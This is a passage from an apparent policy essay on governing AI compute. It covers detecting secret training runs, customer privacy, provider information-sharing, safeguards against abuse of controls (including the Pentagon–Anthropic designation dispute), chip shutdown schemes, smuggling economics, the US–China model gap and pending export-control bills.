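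Even an error rate of 3.1% leads to the same problem as the customer screen. Suppose 10,000 rented machines are declared to be running finished models, but 20 of them are secretly training. The classifier would catch nearly all 20 and wrongly flag about 305 others, so only 6% of its flags would be right. In the study, 97% were right because training made up a large share of the runs. A provider can reduce false alarms by raising the confidence threshold for flagging a job, but the classifier will then miss more training. Rahman and Tajdari expect providers to prefer a high threshold and a regulator searching for secret training to prefer a low one.

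Providers could also reduce false alarms by waiting for a persistent pattern. A large training run lasts for weeks, so a provider loses little by acting after a day of suspicious readings instead of after thirty seconds. Waiting would remove false alarms caused by brief accidents, but not those caused by an unusual, legitimate job that looks like training all the time.

The readings are only as reliable as the system that delivers them. A provider can take its own readings of a cloud tenant's activity because the tenant controls the software it runs but not the underlying machine. A government checking the provider lacks this advantage because the provider controls everything in the building. Rahman and Tajdari say such a check would require chips protected against false readings. Their results assume this protection and do not show that anyone has built it.

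Even a perfect classifier could only distinguish training from running finished models. That would help enforce a rule that restricts the first and permits the second, as the treaty proposal by Scher and co-authors does. It would help less with the November 2026 rule, which limits access to computing power for either purpose. It also could not confirm that a customer used its chips only for recommendations, because recommendation systems have to be trained too.

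### Customer privacy

Of the information a provider might use to check a customer, bills and account records are the least intrusive, because the provider needs them to run its business. Readings of power and temperature reveal more, and the customer's code and data reveal almost everything. A sensible provider would start with the records and ask for more only if they gave it a specific reason for doubt. Microsoft got results from business records alone when it investigated the Israeli military's use of its cloud.

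Physical readings can still reveal secrets. Rahman and Tajdari cite research by Maia and colleagues, who inferred the structure of neural networks from the magnetic field around a chip's power cable. Readings taken once a second are much coarser, but over several months they could show when a company was training a new model and how large the effort was. That would interest competitors, including the biggest cloud providers, which develop AI models themselves.

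A provider can limit the danger by letting only its compliance staff see the readings and deleting them after a fixed period unless a case is open. It could also keep the classifier's result and discard the readings, which protects the customer better but makes a wrong result harder to challenge. The best compromise is probably to keep the readings briefly for everyone and longer for customers under review, who may need them to prove their innocence.

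Some customers, such as hospitals, want an encrypted service in which even the provider cannot read their data. A rule that required providers to inspect content would make such services illegal or useless. Providers could still classify what these customers run from power use and temperature, at least in principle, and this is one of the best reasons to develop that method.

### Sharing information between providers

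A customer can get past the checks of careful providers by renting from several of them. Suppose a Chinese developer rents 11 million TPP from each of four unconnected data centres in different countries. Each operator sees a customer below the American threshold, but the developer has access to 44 million TPP in total.

Rahman and Tajdari cite an argument by Seferis and Fist (2025) that regulators can detect a training run split between providers. This only works if each provider can recognise training on its own machines, because otherwise the combined records would be unreliable. Providers also have to share their records, because one provider may see only a modest training job, while the combined records show that four such jobs started on the same day and belong to the same parent company.

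Providers would need to send a central office only a few facts about each customer above a certain size: the company's registration number, its ultimate owner, the capacity it rents, the dates, and whether the work looks like training. The office would add up each ultimate owner's rentals, since a developer that wanted to hide its total use would rent through a different subsidiary at each site. It would ask the providers for details only when a total crossed the threshold.

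Having providers exchange lists directly would be simpler, but worse for customers and for competition. A provider could use the lists to find out which of its rivals' customers were growing and offer them a discount. A mistaken suspicion could also spread from one provider to all the others, leaving an innocent customer with nowhere to rent. American law sets a partial precedent by protecting banks from certain lawsuits when they share information about suspected money laundering. Cloud providers would need similar protection, along with a duty to correct false entries and tell everyone who had received them.

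A central office has weaknesses too. Like a chip registry, it would hold information that foreign spies would want to steal. It would also depend on every important provider taking part. An American office could require reports from American companies and make reporting a condition of export licences for foreign ones, but it could not compel a Chinese provider that runs Chinese-made or smuggled chips. Customers who expected to fail the checks elsewhere would have a reason to use that provider.

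## Guarding against misuse by those who run the controls

The regulators, chip makers, cloud providers and allied governments that enforce a compute limit can misuse it. A minister may maliciously cut off a critic's computing power, or a misguided official may order a shutdown because of a technical misunderstanding. Heim and colleagues warn that intrusive controls could infringe civil liberties and entrench authoritarian governments.

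They propose limiting the types of control a government can use, the information it can demand and the organisations it can regulate. They also want procedural safeguards, including public comment on new rules, judicial review, inspectors general to investigate misconduct inside agencies, and protection for whistleblowers. American law already contains versions of most of these, so their record gives some idea of how well they would work.

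### Surveillance and leaked secrets

Enforcing a limit requires records of who uses large amounts of computing power and what they use it for. A security service could search those records for journalists or opposition groups, and a corrupt official could pass one company's plans to another.

The simplest protection is to collect less information. Heim and colleagues expect identity checks to place almost no privacy burden on consumers if they apply only to direct buyers of large amounts of AI computing. A law could also require officials to log every search and have an inspector general review the log. These reviews would catch an employee snooping out of curiosity more reliably than a search ordered by a minister. Inspectors general also depend on the government's tolerance, and President Trump dismissed more than a dozen in January 2025.

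A more ambitious safeguard is a check that reveals only whether a developer kept the rule. One version uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a chip that is meant to be unreadable even to the machine's owner:

1. The regulator and the developer agree on a small program that adds up the FLOP in a training run and compares the total with the limit.
2. The program runs inside the sealed area during training.
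3. The chip signs the result, which states only whether the total was below the limit and which program calculated it.
4. The regulator checks the signature without seeing the developer's data or model.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concludes that sealed environments on AI chips still need research. It reports that they do not yet work across several chips at once, but a frontier training run uses thousands. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in similar environments on ordinary processors.

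Under another proposal, the developer would save copies of the model's weights at intervals and keep a record of the training data. An inspector would choose a few stretches of training and rerun them to see whether they gave the recorded result. To keep the weights secret, the inspector would rerun them on a neutral cluster that both sides trusted. Nobody has yet developed a secure and efficient version.

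Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret if officials can keep asking questions. Suppose they know that a run used between 10²² and 10²⁶ FLOP, a range of about 13 doublings. Each well-chosen question halves the number of doublings left, so four questions are enough to find the total to within a factor of two. The law should therefore specify which question officials may ask and how often.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

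A government could also use compute controls to punish a company for political reasons. The best recent test of the safeguards against this involves a ban on an AI company rather than a compute limit, but it raises the same problem of how a company can challenge an exclusion that the government justifies on national security grounds.

Anthropic develops the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit all lawful uses. The company agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that existing law was not written for the amount of surveillance AI makes possible.

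On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, gave Anthropic three days to accept. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers whose products could expose government systems to sabotage or spying. Alternatively, he said, he might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.

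The formal designation followed on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic received notice by email the next day, and that on 6 March the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

The Pentagon had a serious reason to object to Anthropic's terms. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a supplier of essential AI creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. Commanders need to know in advance what their software can do, and elected governments have a better claim than a private company to decide which lawful operations to conduct. But the Pentagon could have dealt with this by choosing another supplier. Nobody disputed that it was free to do so, and the lawsuits concerned the much wider penalties.

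Because the designation rested on two different laws, Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts, and they reached opposite conclusions.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A military procurement law | A 2018 law on supply-chain security |
| Whether Anthropic was a supply-chain risk | No | Yes, whatever its motives |
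| Whether the government broke the Constitution | Yes, by retaliating against criticism and giving no hearing | No |
| Result | Judgment for Anthropic on most claims | Designation upheld by two votes to one |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the government's evidence as slim. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum, and its main fear was that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not do this, because it has no access to a model once the Pentagon installs it, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government stopped defending the claim during the case. It also conceded that Hegseth had no legal basis for barring military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

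The appeals court gave the Pentagon more deference on national security. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read words such as "manipulate" and "deny" in the 2018 law neutrally, so a company could be a risk without intending harm. Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress was concerned with deceptive, subversive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk simply by being willing and able to enforce restrictions the Pentagon considers unreasonable. CCIA is a technology industry association that had supported Anthropic in court.

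According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national security risk. This partly fits the Californian findings, since a developer that cannot change an installed model still decides how to train the next one, but the same is true of every AI developer that supplies the Pentagon.

### Notice, reasons and appeal

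The dispute is good evidence for requiring notice before a government cuts a company off. The California court held that, except in urgent cases, officials must tell a company that they plan to label it a security risk, disclose their unclassified evidence and let it reply in writing. A letter from Anthropic could have corrected the Pentagon's mistake about remote access. But the court also found that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic, which a letter would not have changed.

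Appealing to the body that made the decision seems to have achieved little. Anthropic asked the Pentagon on 17 April to withdraw its supply chain risk designation, according to MLex's *Anthropic says supply chain risk designation 'fit for decision' on appeal*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in early June and that Anthropic complained it should have heard sooner.

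The courts were more independent but took months, a delay that a smaller company might not have survived. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the designation until it ruled. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference in how the military obtains AI during a conflict. The deadline for removing Anthropic's products fell on 2 September, more than three weeks before the court ruled.

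On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives officials "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November.

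A compute law could give companies a faster remedy. For example, an order to cut off a customer could lapse after 30 days unless an independent judge confirmed it. The government could still act at once in an emergency, but it would have to produce its evidence while the company was still in business.

Providers can also deny service for bad reasons, so they need similar rules. They should publish their restrictions in advance and apply them to every customer. But a provider's freedom to refuse service can protect the public from a government, which is how Anthropic saw its restriction on mass surveillance.

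### Hidden access to chips

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors, or hidden means of access, in its H20 chip. Nvidia had designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with American export limits. The regulator noted that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips. It also said that, according to American AI experts, Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents, but published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

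In a blog post on 5 August, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, said that the company's chips had no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. He argued that nobody should add them, mainly because criminals and hostile states could exploit any built-in means of access. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have let officials decrypt telephone calls, and researchers found serious flaws in it. Reber did not object to optional monitoring software that the chip's owner controls.

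China's accusation against Nvidia remains unproven, and it served the government's aim of getting companies to buy Chinese chips. But customers cannot easily verify Nvidia's denial, since a modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors and its design is secret. China's broader concern was also reasonable, because the Chip Security Act, which included location checks, was already before Congress, and researchers were openly designing chips that needed a licence to keep working.

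Outside audits would help settle disputes like this one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions proposals to base a chip's security processor on a published design that anyone could examine. But the factory might not follow that design. According to the paper, a backdoor inserted during design, manufacture or packaging is a more serious threat from states than tampering with individual chips, because it could affect an entire production run. Auditors would therefore also need to cut open a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design.

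### Remote shutdown and the consent of several parties

A publicly known shutdown mechanism is also dangerous. Anyone who stole the key that authorises licences might be able to extort the chips' owners, and a government could threaten to disable an ally's data centres during a trade dispute.

The encryption could also fail. One design permanently builds the information for checking licences into the chip, which makes it hard to alter but also hard to replace. McGuire notes that on 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency and major technology companies urged organisations to upgrade their encryption because advances in AI had put current systems at risk. Software can often be updated within days, but replacing the chips in every data centre would take years.

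Some designers would slow an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance instead of stopping it. A cluster of 20,000 chips would then do the work of 200, which might keep a hospital's most important systems running but would make frontier training impractical.

The main safeguard against abuse is to require several parties to agree before anyone disables a chip. Suppose n governments each hold a key, and a shutdown needs k of them. If each government independently uses its key with probability q, the chance of a shutdown is

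P = Σ C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, for i from k to n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i governments from n. As an illustration, suppose each key has a 5% chance of misuse or theft in a given year. When a shutdown is justified, each government has an 80% chance of agreeing in time.

| Keys needed | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year | Chance that a justified shutdown succeeds |
|---|---|---|
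| The only key | 5% | 80% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 94% |
| All 5 | 0.00003% | 33% |

A majority rule does better than a single key on both measures, while unanimity usually prevents justified shutdowns. But in practice the risks would be correlated. Close allies might support each other in a dispute, and one software flaw could expose all five keys. The benefit depends on finding governments with different interests and having them use different equipment.

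Some researchers propose operating licences that all or most of a group of governments must approve. If approval had to be unanimous, any one government could shut down the chips by refusing to sign. Even with a majority rule and the same 80% chance that each government signs on time, about 6% of renewals would fail. Monthly renewals would then carry a 51% chance of at least one shutdown within a year.

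It would be safer for chips in general use to keep running unless the governments agree to disable them. Smuggled chips would then be harder to stop, because the governments would have to identify them and vote.

Heim and colleagues describe a narrower scheme in which several parties share a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs and inference jobs. They compare it to permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A start switch would not affect ordinary computing, but nobody has built a prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists several unanswered questions, including who would choose the parties and what would happen if one of them did not respond.

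Many countries would probably refuse to let foreigners disable their computers. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites with the consent of the countries concerned, but it cannot switch off a reactor. A compute agreement that allowed inspections but not remote shutdown would be weaker, though more governments might sign it.

### Favouritism and concentrated power

Whoever allocates large amounts of computing power has considerable control over who can build advanced AI. Large companies may lobby for rules that their smaller rivals cannot afford to follow, and governments may favour their own firms. In five countries, the November 2026 rule lets American companies file reports instead of waiting for a licence, as local competitors must. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that officials could also use central control to suppress academic and open-source research.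 Countries with few or no advanced chips would have little influence over how other governments used these powers.

Having separate bodies write, enforce and review the rules should make favouritism harder. BIS writes most American rules on chips, decides licence applications and investigates violations. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, but they and BIS all answer to the president. Dividing the work among them offers little protection if the president wants to favour somebody.

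Outside review of export controls is weak. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts the Bureau of Industry and Security's decisions from the law that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. A company on the Entity List can ask to be removed, but the request goes to the committee of government departments that controls the list. The committee adds companies by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote, so a single department can keep a company listed.

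Legislators can add expiry dates to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent, but governments sometimes get around them. The Export Administration Act lapsed in August 2001, and successive presidents kept its regulations in force until 2018 by renewing a declaration of national emergency every year. An expiry date would probably work better if it applied to a specific decision, such as the listing of one company. Renewal should require new evidence and the agreement of someone who did not make the original decision.

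### Sellers who police their own customers

Governments rely on sellers to check customers because sellers have the information, but sellers also have an interest in the outcome. McGuire says the hearings on Nvidia in December 2026 illustrated the risks of outsourcing export enforcement to private companies.

Sellers have reasons to be too strict with small customers, although the usual worry is that they are too lenient with large ones. Suppose a cloud provider's automatic screen flags a customer who brings in $10 of profit a month. A proper review, taking three hours at $60 an hour, would cost $180, or 18 months' profit from that customer. Closing the account without a review is cheaper, even though the customer is probably innocent. Fining providers for every harmful customer they miss would make this worse, unless they also had to compensate customers they wrongly cut off.

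Providers may also compete with the customers they check. Heim, Fist and colleagues note that many leading AI companies either run their own data centres or have partnerships with large cloud providers, such as OpenAI with Microsoft and Anthropic with Amazon and Google. American and British regulators were already examining these relationships when the paper appeared. The researchers expect their scheme to have little effect on competition because it would cover only very large computing jobs. But the customers running those jobs are the most likely to be the provider's rivals, so this limit is only partly reassuring.

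They also say that providers should not be able to avoid the rules by classifying their own AI work as internal. Otherwise a company could subject its competitors to checks that its own researchers never faced.

Outside auditors could look for both kinds of bias by examining samples of the customers a provider approved and those it refused. The regulator should choose the auditors and charge the provider for them, because auditors who depend on the provider for future work have a reason to overlook problems. Auditors also need access to the original records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a finding that the most demanding type of AI audit, which aims to detect active deception, is not yet feasible.

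Employees may notice misuse long before an auditor does. Whistleblower laws should protect staff at regulators as well as at companies, and give them a lawful way to show confidential records to someone outside their organisation, such as a judge or a legislative committee. Otherwise, an employee who revealed that a minister had misused a chip registry could be prosecuted for leaking trade secrets.

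### Whether the controls threaten liberty more than the uses they prevent

Opponents of compute controls can point out that governments have often abused powers of surveillance and licensing, whereas AI has not yet caused the kind of catastrophe that the strictest limits are meant to prevent. The controls would also outlast their designers, so a later and less scrupulous government could inherit a register of all large computers, and perhaps the means to switch them off. If only governments and their approved companies could build powerful AI, nobody else would have comparable tools to scrutinise or resist them.

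This argument becomes stronger as training becomes more efficient, because officials would have to monitor ever smaller machines to prevent the same danger. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller's argument that governing AI compute as a general capability would require total control of distributed computing, which Mueller considers unrealistic at best. A government that tried would end up inspecting ordinary businesses and eventually homes.

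Defenders of compute limits can reply that power over AI is already concentrated. A few companies and governments hold most of the advanced chips, and without regulation they have to tell the public very little about how they use them. Catastrophes also endanger liberty, because after a deadly attack or an epidemic involving AI, a frightened legislature would probably pass harsher controls with less debate and fewer safeguards. And a limit on the largest projects does not have to affect more than a handful of companies.

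The defenders seem right about reporting, testing and inspection for a small number of very large projects. These measures place little burden on anyone else, and an official who abused them could do only limited damage before a court intervened. Their case is much weaker for remote shutdown, which a bad government could use immediately and on a large scale.

Legislators could deal with ever smaller machines by setting in advance a minimum size below which officials could not monitor a computer without a warrant. Some dangerous projects would eventually fit below that minimum, and the government would have to rely on ordinary criminal investigations to find them.

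## Judging whether a limit holds and is worth its cost

A compute limit costs lawful users money and gives officials powers they could abuse, so it should achieve something in return. An assessor can ask how much computing power still reaches the people the limit should exclude, how much expense and delay evasion causes them, how soon anyone discovers the evasion, and what lawful users lose.

### What an assessor can measure now

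How much leakage is tolerable depends on the purpose of the limit. A limit that aims to slow a rival country can succeed even if a fifth of the rival's chips are smuggled, because the rival still has fewer than it wants. A limit that aims to prevent every training run above a certain size can fail because of one hidden cluster. For the second purpose, the most useful figure is how much an evader can compute before anyone finds the machines:

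compute before discovery = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

The roughly 8,160 chips in the Manhattan case would perform 10²⁶ FLOP, California's threshold, in a year if each ran at 40% of an H100's peak speed.

In the known cases, discovery was slow. Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, changed hands in November 2023 and was added to the Entity List three years later. About ten months passed between the Manhattan shipments and the indictment. According to McGuire, Nvidia's chief executive told senators that he probably learned around 2025 that people might be smuggling the company's chips into China. Researchers had already published a report on the subject in October 2023. These cases probably make discovery look faster than it is, because they leave out schemes that nobody has found.

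| Test | Best measure in late 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage | Estimates of smuggled chips, court records | Nobody has compared chips sold with chips in working data centres |
| Added cost | Black-market price compared with the US price | Most reported prices are asking prices |
| Added delay | Months between comparable American and Chinese models | The delay has several causes |
| Time to discovery | Dates in court and agency records | Undiscovered schemes are missing |
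| Losses to lawful users | Delayed sales, licence waiting times, wrongly closed accounts | Nobody counts the projects that people abandoned |

BIS could improve the leakage estimate by inspecting some buyers at random. If chips were missing at 10 of 100 randomly chosen sites, the share of all sites with missing chips would probably be between 5% and 18%. Inspections of suspicious buyers catch more smugglers but cannot produce that estimate.

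### Why three checks can be no better than one

Suppose three checks each catch half of all attempts at evasion. If they are independent, an attempt gets past all three with probability

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5%

If the same forged record defeats all three, an attempt that passes the first will pass the others too, and the three checks together miss 50%. Most real systems fall somewhere in between. If a share c of attempts relies on a record common to all n checks, and each check misses a share m, then

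share missed = c × m + (1 − c) × mⁿ

With three checks that each miss half, even a c of 20% raises the share missed from 12.5% to 20%.

In the Manhattan case, prosecutors say the same replica servers were ready for two inspections, one by the seller's staff and one by the Commerce Department. The second inspection would have added little to the first. A fourth check that relied on the same record would leave the share of attempts missed at 50%, while an independent check that caught only 20% of attempts would reduce it to 40%. An assessor should therefore find out what evidence each check uses before counting the checks.

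The difference can determine whether smuggling pays. Suppose a smuggler buys B300 servers for $600,000 each and loses any that a check catches. If 12.5% get through, the smuggler must buy eight to deliver one, at a cost of $4.8 million, which is more than the highest reported Chinese price of $3.4 million. If half get through, each delivered server costs $1.2 million and the trade is very profitable.

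The same reasoning gives a rough minimum for the share of servers that get through. A smuggler who buys servers for $0.6 million each and resells them for $3.4 million must deliver at least 18% of them (0.6 / 3.4) to break even. Bribes, transport and resale prices below $3.4 million would all raise that minimum. But the estimate fails if most checks block the smuggler's purchase, because a smuggler who never paid for a server loses very little.

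Extra checks also block a larger share of honest buyers. If each of three independent checks wrongly rejects 2% of them and any one rejection blocks the sale, the system turns away 5.9% of honest buyers.

### How far Chinese models lag behind American ones

The main aim of the US controls on China is to keep Chinese AI behind American AI, so the gap between the two countries' models is an obvious measure of success. The US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrowed a method from school examinations to measure it. The method estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which models solved which tasks, on the assumption that

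chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI (2026) concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had tested, was about eight months behind the American frontier. On CAISI's scale, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so on a task that DeepSeek solved half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

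DeepSeek's own tests put the same model about two months behind. Both organisations have an interest in the answer, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some private ones, which developers could not have tuned their models to. On one public mathematics exam, DeepSeek scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. The wider gap on the private test is a reason for caution about the Stanford finding that the countries' best models are 2.7% apart, cited in Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026).

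The release of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July led to a similar disagreement. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models in a test of building web pages and other software that users see. A week later, the British and American testing institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In another test of 41 tasks, the best models achieved the most serious kind of software break-in on 20, and Kimi K3 achieved it on none. Kimi K3 was close to the frontier in some kinds of work and well behind in others.

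Two other sources track the gap over time. Epoch AI compares the countries on a general index of capability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares the cyber-attack skills of open-weight models with those of the leading closed models. Anyone can download open-weight models, and the best ones are Chinese. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) summarises AISI's July results, and AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) updates them.

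| Source | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General capability since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Clark | Open models' cyber skills through most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| Clark | Open models' cyber skills, July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro (October 2026) and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) on three simulated networks | About 4 months between releases |

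AISI thinks the gap has stayed about the same since July. On a separate general index, Kimi K3.1 Pro is still 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). The lag in 2026 seems to be roughly four to eight months, probably shorter than in 2025.

### How much of the lag the controls caused

None of these figures isolates the effect of the controls. Epoch AI's comparison begins in 2023, after the United States had started to restrict chips, so it has no baseline from before the controls. American developers also have far more money. Caixin Global puts private American investment in AI at $285.9 billion. Distillation, by contrast, lets Chinese developers catch up without matching American compute.

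Chinese developers have themselves blamed a shortage of chips. In a 2024 interview with the Chinese news site 36Kr, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In its December 2025 technical report on V3.2, DeepSeek said the model had less knowledge of the world than leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. The statement in the report is more believable because it admits a specific weakness in a model DeepSeek wanted people to use, though a company might exaggerate a shortage to excuse a weak product or win government support.

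The lag also doesn't capture every effect of a shortage, because it compares only each country's best model, which may need just one large cluster. A country with few chips can train one very good model and still struggle to run it for millions of customers, or to try out as many research ideas as its rivals. An assessment of the controls should therefore also cover prices, waiting times and usage limits on Chinese AI services. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 cheaper than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, which is evidence against a severe shortage, though a developer can choose to sell at a loss.

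Chinese chip makers are growing, but from a low base. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Each has roughly four-fifths of an H100's peak speed, so that output would equal about 480,000 H100s, or about half the number of H200s that Chinese buyers might have obtained under the January 2026 licensing policy. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling licensed H200s, so those imports are not arriving. The prices Chinese buyers offer for smuggled B300s suggest that they do not yet consider domestic chips an adequate substitute.

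### Three bills before Congress

By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026) had published news of the plan in July. Faisal says the last lawmaker who had to approve the plan, Tim Scott, did so on 3 December.

The AI OVERWATCH Act (U.S. Senate, *S. 4456*, 2026) has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The negotiated bill would write the ban on sales of Blackwell chips to China into law for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and restrict Chinese companies' remote access to chips abroad. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, adds that it would speed up exports to allies by trusted American companies.

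An earlier bill, the GAIN AI Act, would have made chip makers serve American customers before Chinese ones. It passed the Senate, but according to Lawfare, Congress dropped it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The new act would mainly stop a president from relaxing the Blackwell ban as abruptly as BIS relaxed its policy on the H200. It would do little to reduce smuggling.

The Chip Security Act's location checks would mainly help by speeding up discovery, though the negotiated version would accept inventory monitoring instead. On 30 November, Nvidia said that foreign companies that rent out its chips would have to adopt its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, which can track processors for US audits.

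The MATCH Act concerns chipmaking machines. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says it would cover every facility run by five Chinese companies, including Huawei and the chip maker SMIC. McGuire says it would ban exports to China of all of ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most sophisticated chip-printing tools China can still buy.

The MATCH Act would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching controls. After that, the United States would apply its own rules to their companies, on the grounds that their machines contain American technology. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains that a company that defied those rules could lose access to American technology, be fined and have assets seized.

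This threat could close a large gap in the controls, but it puts much of the burden on allies. ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that the bill raises serious questions for European allies and their relations with Washington. The United States also needs those governments to inspect data centres and share intelligence, and they may be less willing to help if it coerces their companies.

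### Whether the controls buy time or speed self-sufficiency

Supporters of the controls argue that chip-making is so difficult that China will need many years to replace what it cannot buy. FDD Action (2026) points out that chip-making machines need constant servicing by the engineers who build them, and argues that ending this service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. That argument applies less well to the current bill, because negotiators replaced the ban on servicing with a requirement for American permission.

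Opponents argue that every restriction gives Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic suppliers. A Chinese chip maker would otherwise have to persuade customers to accept an inferior product, but controls leave those customers few alternatives, and their orders pay for the next design. The United States also loses influence, since it cannot threaten to withhold chips that China no longer needs. Beijing has separately called the three bills a threat to global supply chains, as Chow (2026) reports in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*.

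Both effects can be real, and the disagreement is partly about how China would behave if the controls ended. The Chinese government was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips when Nvidia could still sell them the H20. If that pressure would continue without the controls, the controls speed up China's self-sufficiency less than opponents claim. If Chinese companies would otherwise have kept buying from Nvidia, opponents have the better case.

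They also disagree about when a lead matters most. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within three years should value a delay of several months now, even if China becomes self-sufficient sooner, while someone who expects the competition to last 20 years should worry more about losing that influence. The delay is also worth more if the United States uses it well, for example to secure models against theft or improve safety tests.

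Controls on chip-making machines seem easier to defend than controls on chips. A ban on chips alone creates customers for Huawei, while limits on the machines also restrict how many chips Huawei can make for them. The machines are large and few, and they need regular visits from foreign engineers, so a missing one is much harder to hide than a missing server. But controls on machines will also create eager customers for Chinese toolmakers.

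### What a cap agreed between states would involve

A treaty that capped training would have to meet a stricter standard than an export control. The proposal by Scher and co-authors (2025), with its cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, is one of the most detailed. Barnett sets out how a regime based on it would work:

1. Governments prohibit training above the threshold.
2. Owners move all clusters of AI chips above a certain size into monitored data centres.
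3. Monitoring devices check that nobody uses those chips for prohibited training or tampers with them.
4. Governments track chip production, so that new chips go only to monitored data centres.
5. Governments restrict research that would make the threshold ineffective, such as work on distributed training.
6. Each government applies these rules at home, and other governments verify that it does.

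People could keep using existing models, so the treaty would cost less than a general shutdown. But if someone trained a catastrophically dangerous model, inspectors would also have to monitor who was running it, even on small clusters.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose a similar "pause button". They compare it to a tax system, in which a code sets the rules, employers withhold tax from wages and auditors look for cheats. They also suggest that governments lower the cap whenever a new model reaches a given score on a broad set of capability tests with less compute than the previous best, although they admit that nobody has yet chosen the tests.

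No treaty could stop every run just above 10²⁴ FLOP. Eighty H100s running at 40% of peak speed could do that much computation in a year. The world has about 20 million frontier AI chips, so a regime that tracked 99.99% of them would still miss about 2,000.

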